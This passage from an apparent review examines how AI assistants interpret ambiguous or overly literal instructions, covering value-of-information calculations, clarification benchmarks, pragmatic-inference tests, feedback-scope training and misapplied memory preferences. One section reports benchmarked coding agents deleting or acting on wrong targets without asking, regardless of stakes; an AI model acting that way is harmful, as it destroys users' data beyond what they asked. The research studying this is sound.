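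The same rule applies to any question. The assistant works out the best action after each possible answer, averages the results, and subtracts the result of the best action it could take now. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information, and a question is worth asking when this value exceeds the penalty for asking. If archiving is the best action now, the value of asking about the folder is 10 − (6 + 4p), or 4(1 − p).

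A question can be worth more to a system that is learning a lasting preference. At p = 0.9, the answer is worth only 0.4 if it applies to one folder, which is too little to justify asking, but 1.2 if it applies to three.

The value of a question depends on more than how much uncertainty it removes. The assistant is equally uncertain when the chance that the user meant "archive" is 3.5% and when it is 96.5%. At 96.5% an answer is worth only 0.14, because the assistant can safely archive without asking. At 3.5% an answer is worth 3.85, because without it the assistant has to choose between a probable nuisance and a small risk of disaster. If the assistant asked whenever its confidence fell below some threshold, it would treat the two cases alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such thresholds with the value-of-information rule in a guessing game, medical diagnosis,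 flight booking and online shopping. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

Even an important fact may not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory whose records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable recipe stays the same, so an agent choosing the recipe gains nothing by asking about the price.

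A language model can estimate these values for requests in ordinary language. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, the system simulates the answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would be. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. In a test on household tasks, the system satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

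Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider the case where the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose that replying "no, delete them" lowers the payoff by 1, the same as answering a question. Archiving first then yields 10p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + p, which is never worse than asking. In their question-answering test, the system likewise estimated that asking often had no advantage over answering and being corrected. This depends on the user noticing the mistake and on the mistake being reversible, so it does not justify deleting first. General-purpose reasoning models weighed these trade-offs poorly, and they asked fewer questions at higher levels of reasoning effort.

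A system also has to choose a good question. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty. The paper's method scores a question by how far the exchange shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal. This favours specific questions, but a shift in belief is useful only if it leads to a better action.

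### Telling people which feature is uncertain

Two robot studies from 2026 tested whether people teach better when a robot tells them what it is uncertain about. In both, the demonstrations were incomplete, but nobody gave the robot an incomplete or ambiguous command, so the studies are evidence about how to ask, not about how to interpret a command.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee. If the cup stays upright every time but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to each feature, to identify the features the person probably wasn't attending to. It then tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance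 to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. It learns from these using a separate β for each feature, so the new demonstrations count mainly as evidence about the laptop, and the old ones as evidence about everything else.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, and the researchers measured on a normalised scale how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward. Naming the uncertain feature raised the score by 0.021. Requesting demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016.

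Most of this benefit depended on the separate βs. Without them, the demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the researchers used the separate βs in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation changed what people paid attention to, but it helped mainly by giving the robot reason to assume what each demonstration was about. It did not significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the twelve preferred it. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

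In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot requests comparisons instead of demonstrations. It first discards what it had inferred about the poorly demonstrated features and keeps what it learned about the others. This makes it choose pairs of paths that differ mainly in the uncertain features, and it tells the person to focus on those features. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved performance over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case.

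In a study with another twelve people, discarding those inferences and explaining the questions each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also reduced the reported workload, but they limited what the robot could learn from people's answers. In simulations with only one uncertain feature, explained questions helped at first, but performance declined as more answers came in. If people judge two paths only by distance from a person, the robot doesn't learn how much that distance matters compared with, say, keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. As in the earlier study, the researchers told the system which features were uncertain. In practice, any mistakes it made in identifying them would carry over into its questions.

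### Agents that guess and agents that ask too much

Researchers programmed the robots in these studies to ask questions, but language-model agents have to notice for themselves that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this with 500 real software issues. Each agent received either the full description or a shortened version without key details, and could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full version. The models almost never asked unless the prompt mentioned the option, and stronger encouragement did not always help them ask at the right times.

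| Model and prompt | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it could ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strongly encouraged | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strongly encouraged | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongly encouraged | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, strongly encouraged | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, which is the only reason it rarely missed a gap. Compulsory interaction raised success on the shortened issues by up to 74% compared with no interaction. The better agents explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue and Qwen averaged six, but they obtained about the same amount of information.

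Newer models still had trouble in a harder test. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators hid three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of these gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database doesn't define "quick". A simulated person supplies a detail only if the agent's question targets it. The table gives the results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

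| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that hit a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The scores are so low partly because an agent has to find every gap to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four only 14% of the time. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask, compared with 67–85% when it had all the details.

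The GPT models rarely asked questions and went ahead on wrong assumptions, while Gemini asked broad or poorly aimed questions on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for finding gaps without wasting questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on, so the skill seems trainable. *ClarEval* (2026), which tested eleven coding agents, likewise penalises redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

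Wrong guesses do more damage when an agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested requests like "clean up this folder" on simulated infrastructure. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old branches or clearing caches, and varied how clearly each request stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. The agents could act without anyone's approval. When the request named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong target 75.1% of the time.

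The stakes had little effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. In the folder example, this is like ignoring that a wrong deletion is 110 worse than the right action while a wrong archiving is only 4 worse. The agents did ask more questions when the target was vague, probably because it is easy to ask which of several objects the user means.

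How often agents asked depended on both the model and the software around it. Across the five combinations of model and software tested, agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with its own developer's software and in 10.5% with another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains the difference. Most of the models tested were small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

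Agents that ask questions also need to ask about the right things. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks with some facts missing from the records, and used a solver to calculate which of them could change the best plan. They paired some of these facts with similar-sounding ones that could not. In one task, the best plan depends on whether vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not on whether vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the ones that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test is strict in that the person answers only questions about specific objects, while an ordinary user might also reply helpfully to "Is there anything else I should know?"

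### Answers that are incomplete or ambiguous

Most of these benchmarks use simulated users, who tend to answer more fully than people do. Tang and colleagues also recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people answered an agent's questions and responded to its plans. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies.

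Sometimes the person can't answer. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that users often would not know. A person may also reply to the question about the folder with "just tidy it up", which could mean that either action is fine or that the person hasn't understood why the assistant is asking. The assistant then has to interpret the answer, as it did the command.

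The calculation can allow for vague replies. Suppose "archive" and "delete" are equally likely, so archiving immediately is worth 8, and a fraction v of replies are too vague to favour either reading. If the assistant archives after a vague reply and does what the user wants after a clear one, asking yields 9 − 2v, which is better than 8 only if fewer than half the replies are vague. If 43% were vague, asking would yield 8.14, barely more than archiving immediately.

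Misread answers are more dangerous than vague ones, because the assistant acts on them. Suppose it mistakes "archive" for "delete", or the reverse, with probability e, and does what it thinks it heard. Asking then yields 9 − 57e, which is better than archiving immediately only if the assistant misreads fewer than about 1.8% of answers. At an error rate of 5%, it should archive even if it hears "delete", because the risk of losing files the user wanted outweighs the benefit of deleting unwanted ones. It then has no reason to ask, since no answer would change what it does.

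## Readings that are too literal or too broad

An assistant that has understood an instruction still has to decide where else it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This clearly covers the next email to the boss, but an assistant that reads it too literally may put an emoji in a text message to the boss, because a text message is not an email. One that reads it too broadly will also leave emojis out of an email to a friend, even if the user likes them there.

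The assistant that reads the sentence too literally misses something it supports, so its beliefs about text messages don't change. The assistant that reads it too broadly learns something false about the user and will act on it in every conversation.

Bayes' rule shows how much each part of the wording reveals about scope. Suppose the listener considers three things the user might want, with invented probabilities:

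| What the user wants | Probability beforehand | Chance of this wording | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No emojis in emails to the boss, but texts are fine | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| No emojis in any message to the boss | 60% | 50% | 61% |
| No emojis to anyone | 20% | 5% | 2% |

There is a 63% probability that the instruction covers the text message and a 2% probability that it covers the email to the friend. The words "to my boss" are strong evidence that the instruction is limited to the boss, because a user who disliked all emojis would have had no reason to add them. An overly broad reader ignores this evidence. The word "emails" is weaker evidence of a limit, since the user may have said it only because an email was on the screen. The listener also knows that people who avoid emojis in one kind of message to a boss usually avoid them in others, and an overly literal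 reader ignores this background knowledge.

### How well models understand indirect language

Benchmarks from before 2025 generally found that language models read people too literally. The strongest recent models do much better on short, purpose-written examples. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin Chinese by having them choose the intended meaning of indirect remarks from four options. A remark like "The kitchen is a bit warm", for example, may be a request to open a window. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 96.7% of the time in English and 100% in Chinese, while the eight models averaged 86.7% and 80.8%.

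Cao and colleagues also used dialogue from television comedies to test jokes, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. The models' average score in English fell from about 65% on the purpose-written items to 50% on the dialogue, and Gemini's fell from 99% to 87%. The models' mistakes on the dialogue were more often literal readings than those of human participants. Prompting a model to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the proportion of its errors that were literal readings, but prompting it to reason step by step slightly increased it. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate how well the models perform in normal use.

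*VakyArth* (2026) found the same bias in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Five models defaulted to literal readings instead of guessing at random, so more feedback would not average out the errors.

A high score on an implicature test doesn't always show understanding. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) found that models matched people at inferring "not all" from "some". But two of the models scored perfectly even when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some", so these models could have answered from general expectations about the world. Implicatures from recorded telephone conversations were harder. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggested that the speakers played golf near home. People recognised 78% of these implicatures, the best model recognised 60%, and the other leading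 models did worse than chance.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a speaker takes back, or cancels, an implicature. In the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but it handled only 32% of cancellations correctly, partly because it had missed some of the implicatures in the first place. A model with a similar weakness could keep applying the emoji rule after the user mentions that the boss has started sending emojis too.

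Choosing the right meaning from a list is also easier than acting on it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same requests in different styles and gave them to assistants that answer questions about emails or carry out tasks with software tools. An indirect version expressed the request through a hint, a need or an observation. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-terra.

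| Test | Score with original wording | Change with indirect wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about an email archive | 92.8% | −3.2 points |
| Conversations that require several tools | 52.7% | −22.4 points |
| Office email tasks | 90.7% | −10.7 points |

The sizes of the three losses are not comparable because each test measures success differently. In the conversations, the agent mostly left work undone. The share of required tool calls it made fell by 11.3 percentage points, while its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly.

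Formal wording had a similar effect on the two tests with tools. In the office tasks, the agent took no action on 12.2% of formal requests, compared with 0.4% of the originals. Chen and colleagues note that formal requests often put the main verb in a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could forward the report". They suggest that performance depends on how explicit the request is. A language model wrote the variants, and another checked that the meaning was unchanged. Rewording itself may account for some of the drop in the conversations, where even a plain, concise version scored 9.0 points lower.

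Models can also find implications that aren't there. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) paired everyday questions with different situations and asked what the speaker was implying. In one case, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it gave too much weight to the word "confidently".

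On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models scored 67% and people averaged 88%. The researchers chose many of these items because people had disagreed with a model's answer, so the gap is probably wider than in ordinary conversation. Most of the models are also old now. Still, the errors show why a general instruction to look for hidden meanings could replace overly literal readings with overly broad ones. Prompts that discouraged unsupported or uncharitable inferences helped the smaller models but made little difference to the larger ones.

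### Understanding the meaning but following the words

A model that puts an emoji in the text message may have failed to predict that the user would object, or it may have predicted the objection and followed the wording anyway because its developer trained it to. Better comprehension would fix only the first problem.

Developers partly choose how literally their models take instructions. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 guide to Claude 4 that it had trained these models for "more precise instruction following" than earlier generations, and that customers who liked the older models' habit of going "above and beyond" might now have to request it. In 2026, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* told users that this model was likely to take instructions more literally than Opus 4.6. It advised them to re-read their standing instructions, because the model might follow a phrase like "be brief"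 more precisely.

Yet Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the same model as better than Opus 4.6 at handling ambiguity. The two descriptions could both be true if the model had become better at working out what people might mean and also followed their wording more strictly. Both are Anthropic's statements about its own product, without measurements, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its success.

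Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, notes that if a programmer writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude may only suggest changes, even if the programmer wanted it to make them. The guide recommends writing "Change this function" instead. It also offers developers two standing instructions for when the user's intent is unclear. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed, and the other to provide only information and recommendations until the user clearly requests a change. If a paragraph of instructions can switch the model between these behaviours, the model probably recognises both readings and needs guidance on which one to follow.

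A tester can separate the two causes by asking the assistant whether the emoji instruction covers text messages to the boss, then having it draft one in a fresh conversation. If the assistant answers yes but includes an emoji, it has failed to follow the instruction. If it answers no, it has misjudged the scope. The test is imperfect because the question may make the assistant consider a case it would otherwise have missed.

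One argument for literal reading is that it makes an assistant predictable. A user who knows that the assistant will follow the wording can control it by choosing words carefully, and can tell from the instruction what went wrong. Another argument is that literal reading stops the assistant from inventing the user's wishes. An assistant that may act on what people "really" mean can justify almost anything, and the models in *DRInQ* were often wrong about what people meant. Milli and Dragan's theorem also supports literal reading, since a literal listener does better in the worst case.

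The drawback is that users have to anticipate every situation. The coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined show that people don't do this even for a single project. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that people rated responses as more relevant and of higher quality when a prompt told the model to consider implied meaning.

A literal reading can also be too broad. If a user looks at a draft message to their boss and says only "Don't use emojis", the literal meaning covers every message to everyone, so an assistant that follows it will apply the instruction too broadly. The case for literal reading is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo, as in deleting files, and weaker for choices of style.

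Users can reduce both errors by giving a reason. Anthropic's guide contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with an instruction that explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, and it adds that Claude can generalise from the explanation. Likewise, if a user explains that "my boss finds emojis unprofessional", the assistant has reason to apply the emoji rule to text messages to the boss, but not to messages to friends.

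### Training a model on where feedback applies

Stephan and colleagues were among the first to treat overgeneralisation from a single sentence of feedback as a training problem. Their method, C3PO, turns the feedback into examples showing where the model's behaviour should change and where it should stay the same.

GPT-4 first lists categories of requests where the feedback might matter, then writes requests the feedback applies to and others that look related but fall outside its scope. Unrelated requests come from a general dataset. In one of the paper's examples, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet.

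| Position | Example request | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Give only code |
| Near the scope | "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" | Answer as before |
| Outside the scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

The model being trained answers all these requests without the feedback. For the requests inside the scope, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback, which produces a pair of answers with the revised one marked as better. Training minimises a combined loss:

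total loss = preference loss (inside) + λ₁ × preservation loss (outside) + λ₂ × preservation loss (near)

The preference loss comes from a method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model:

preference loss = −ln σ(ln(P_new(revised) / P_old(revised)) − ln(P_new(original) / P_old(original)))

P_old and P_new are the model's probabilities of giving a particular answer before and after training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the expression in the outer brackets becomes ln 4, σ becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

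The preservation losses work in the opposite direction, rising when the model becomes less likely to give its old answer to a request that the feedback doesn't cover. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of these losses.

Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (1 is the best possible score) and how much the model's behaviour changed elsewhere (0 is ideal). The second score averages results for the near and unrelated requests.

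| Method | Improvement inside the scope | Unwanted change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference loss only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation. The averages in the table show a larger one, from 0.503 to 0.150, which is 35 points on the scale and 70% in relative terms, but the model also followed the feedback somewhat less well where it applied. The prompt in the first row already included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant, and having the model reason about relevance first mostly made it apply the feedback less everywhere. Training on the preference loss alone caused as much unwanted change as prompting, so examples of correct behaviour inside the scope were not enough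 to teach the model where the scope ended.

C3PO can still learn the wrong scope, because GPT-4 sets the scope and the user never sees it. If GPT-4 classifies "write a text message to my boss" as a request that only looks related, the preservation loss will train the model to keep using emojis in those messages. The evaluation would not reveal this, since the test requests came from the same process and GPT-4 also did most of the scoring.

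### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Assistants now commonly store users' preferences and add them to later conversations, often without recording when each preference applies. If a user enjoys jokes and emojis in casual chat, the memory entry may be only "prefers a humorous tone", and the assistant has to decide whether this applies to a letter to the tax office.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested ten models on this decision. They wrote ten fictional user profiles, each with five preferences about matters such as tone, format and nicknames, and combined them with 39 formal writing tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. This gave 1,950 decisions about whether a preference belonged in a message. Three of the researchers labelled them independently, and the benchmark kept only cases on which all three agreed. It reports two rates:

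misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

A good assistant has a low rate of applying preferences that don't suit the task and a high rate of applying those that do. If the two rates are equal, the model applies preferences without regard to whether they fit. The last column below shows the misapplication rate when a prompt told the model to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

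| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the extra prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | – |

Models applied stored preferences where they were unsuitable. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Because the average task had 3.3 unsuitable preferences and only 1.7 suitable ones, even GPT-5.2, which separated the two best, applied nearly as many unsuitable preferences (about 1.4 per message) as suitable ones (about 1.5). The models had particular trouble suppressing emojis and nicknames. Every model could list all the stored preferences when asked, so forgetting was not the cause.

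Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more also misapply them more, but the evidence for this across models is weak. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5 for all ten models but drops below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, which follows few preferences of any kind. The first four models in the table apply almost the same share of suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%.

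The comparison within models is more convincing. Both rates went up when the researchers switched on reasoning in two model families. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes a model better at carrying out instructions, and that the model treats each stored preference as an instruction.

The effect of the extra prompt supports this explanation. It cut Gemini's misapplication rate by 74 points and reduced its use of suitable preferences by only 4. Gemini could evidently distinguish unsuitable preferences from suitable ones, but didn't act on the distinction without the prompt. The emoji example shows the same gap between understanding and compliance, but here following the stored words produces the overly broad error. Even with the prompt, DeepSeek misapplied about two in five unsuitable preferences, so the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem.

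The benchmark covers clear cases in formal writing. It gives models preferences with no stated limits, so it doesn't measure how well they respect limits that a user states. All four of the leading models have successors.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a user's preference is valid at first, but the situation then changes. In one example, a user who usually wants the cheapest way to travel is planning a trip with tired parents, and knee pain is one of the constraints. An assistant that still recommends the cheapest option has applied the old preference too broadly. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the assistant sides with the user's past views when it should follow the needs of the present task.

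With the whole conversation available, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 79% of these questions correctly and wrongly followed the old preference in 17%. The researchers then replaced the full conversation with memory systems, which store selected information and retrieve it later. With one called Mem0, accuracy fell to 28%, but the share of answers that followed the old preference rose only to 21%. About half the answers were therefore wrong in some other way, perhaps because the system had lost details of the new situation. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this failure from overuse of the old preference. Overuse was the main problem when the smaller Qwen3-8B used a system called SuperMemory, as the share of answers following the old preference rose from 25% to 57%.

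A cautionary instruction to use memory only when appropriate reduced DeepSeek's performance by 13% to 21% on separate tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. The prompt in *BenchPreS* did much less harm of this kind, possibly because it told models to include suitable preferences as well as to leave out unsuitable ones. Asking "Are you sure?" also lowered average performance with every memory setup the researchers tried.

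### Testing both errors with the same feedback

A practical way to test whether an assistant applies feedback too broadly or too narrowly is to give it one piece of feedback, then tasks well inside, near the edge of, and well outside the feedback's scope. The tasks near the edge should include some that the feedback covers and some that it doesn't. C3PO's nearby requests all fell outside the feedback's scope, so they could show when feedback was applied too broadly but not when it was applied too narrowly.

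| Task after the emoji instruction | Position | Should the assistant avoid emojis? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An email to the boss about a deadline | Inside | Yes |
| A text message to the boss | Near | Yes |
| An email to a close colleague | Near | No |
| A birthday message to a friend | Outside | No |

The answers in the last column depend on the user, so the user should supply them before seeing any drafts. Another user might not want emojis sent to colleagues either. Tasks on which the user has no view should be left out of the scoring.

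The tester runs every task with and without the feedback. This matters because an assistant that never puts emojis in a birthday message hasn't overgeneralised anything. The two error rates are then

missed rate = tasks where the feedback should apply but the assistant ignored it / all tasks where it should apply

overreach rate = tasks where the feedback should not apply but changed the result / all tasks where it should not apply

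Suppose two assistants each complete ten tasks of each of the four kinds in the table. Without the feedback, both would use emojis in every task.

| Tasks without emojis | Literal assistant | Broad assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails to the boss | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Texts to the boss | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Emails to colleagues | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Messages to friends | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
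| Missed rate | 40% | 0% |
| Overreach rate | 0% | 40% |

Both assistants do what the user wants in 32 of the 40 tasks, so an accuracy score of 80% would not distinguish them. Both would get a perfect score on a test with only emails to the boss. Which assistant is better depends on how much the user minds an emoji reaching the boss compared with sounding cold to friends and colleagues.

The tester should also repeat the tasks with the feedback reworded, including as a hint such as "My boss isn't really an emoji person". Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant may pass when given the direct instruction but fail to act on the hint.

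## Critiques that are wrong in detail but point to a real problem

The user's feedback in the emoji examples was correct, and the assistant only had to work out where it applied. Critics can also be mistaken about what is wrong. Suppose a report states, "Sales fell by 10% in 2024 and by another 10% in 2025, a total fall of 19%." A reader replies, "The last figure is factually wrong. Change it to 20%." The figure is right, because the second fall applies to a smaller amount (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). If the assistant makes the change, it will add an error to a correct report, but if it checks the arithmetic and dismisses the complaint, it will leave in place a sentence that confused a reader.

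### Verdict, location, diagnosis and remedy

A full critique contains a verdict that something is wrong, a diagnosis of what is wrong, and a remedy. Many also give the problem's location. The reader of the sales report got the verdict and location right, since the sentence does need work, but got the diagnosis and remedy wrong.

Each part takes more knowledge than the one before. Readers know that they stumbled. They usually know where they noticed it, although the cause may lie earlier, such as a term the writer failed to define two pages back. A diagnosis requires knowing what caused the reaction, and a remedy requires knowing how readers would respond to a text that doesn't exist yet. Even if the critic is more likely right than wrong at every step, the errors accumulate, as these invented figures show:

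| Part | Chance it is right if the earlier parts are | Chance that everything so far is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 90% | 90% |
| Location | 80% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 60% | 43% |
| Remedy | 70% | 30% |

A system that kept only fully correct critiques would reject 70% of these critiques, although 90% of them report a real problem. A critique can also misidentify the problem but suggest a good fix. For example, "Cut this paragraph, it's too long" can be good advice about a short paragraph that is off topic.

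Language models that act as critics can also reach the right verdict for flawed reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and explain why, then used another model to compare the explanations with human critiques. Correct choices often came with flawed critiques, and wrong choices almost always did. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. According to the paper, this is because a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one, whereas a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time.

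A critic can also pick out the relevant part of an answer but judge it wrongly. In a case from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a user claims that a politician admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One answer speculates, without a source, about a minister with a similar name who may have called himself "mesmerized". Human experts marked this speculation down as unsupported and irrelevant, while DeepSeek-R1 singled it out for praise.

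People also have trouble understanding diagnoses. Nelson and Schunn (2009) studied the comments that students wrote on each other's essays. Writers tended to understand a comment better if it gave a location or a solution, and worse if it explained the problem. This is a correlation, and it may arise because critics mainly explain problems that are hard to grasp.

### Exaggeration

Some critiques are false because the critic never meant them literally. A reader who says "this took a million years to read" is not mistaken about the time. In the basic Rational Speech Act equations, the speaker wants the literal listener to believe the truth, so saying something literally false is never her best choice. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, extended the equations by giving the speaker an attitude as well as a fact to convey, and a choice of which to convey:

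Speaker: S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) × exp(−C(u))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ_g P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g)

Here s is the fact, such as how long the reading took, a is the speaker's attitude to it, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. The goal g determines whether she wants to convey the fact, the attitude or both. She is content if the literal listener is right about what she wants to convey, even if he is wrong about the rest. The pragmatic listener doesn't know her goal, so he sums over the possible goals.

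Suppose a text takes either 5 or 20 minutes to read, and the first two columns of figures below show the listener's beliefs. The reader can say "five minutes", "twenty minutes" or "a million years", and is equally likely to want to convey the time or the attitude.

| Reading time | Probability beforehand | Chance that the reader finds it too long | Probability after "a million years" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
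| 5 minutes | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| A million years | Almost 0 | 100% | Almost 0 |

The pragmatic listener knows that the reading didn't take "a million years", so the reader can't be trying to convey the time. But a literal listener who believed the remark would be certain that the reader found the text too long, which makes it the best phrase for conveying that attitude. The pragmatic listener therefore concludes that the reader found the text too long, although the probability of this was only 25% before the remark. The false remark also helps the listener infer the actual time, because the two realistic times now have weights of 0.7 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.6, which gives probabilities of 28% and 72%.

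Kao and colleagues tested the model on remarks about the prices of electric kettles, watches and laptops. Participants read, for example, that a buyer had said a kettle cost 1,000 dollars, and rated how likely various real prices were. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.968. In a second experiment, participants also knew the true price and judged whether the buyer thought it too high. For the same true price, they were more likely to think so if the buyer had exaggerated. The model fitted these judgements less closely, with a correlation of 0.775, partly because the judgements were noisy. A version of the model that assumed buyers only wanted to convey the price took the remarks literally. A version that treated all prices as equally likely also failed to match people's interpretations, so a listener needs to know what kettles normally cost, or how long a text of this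 kind normally takes to read.

The model also covers round numbers. People take "30 minutes" as approximate and "32 minutes" as exact, because a speaker who didn't care about precision wouldn't bother to say 32. Similarly, an editor who complains of "50 mistakes" is probably estimating, while one who complains of "47 mistakes" has probably counted. An assistant that finds 38 mistakes should not treat the complaint of "50 mistakes" as false.

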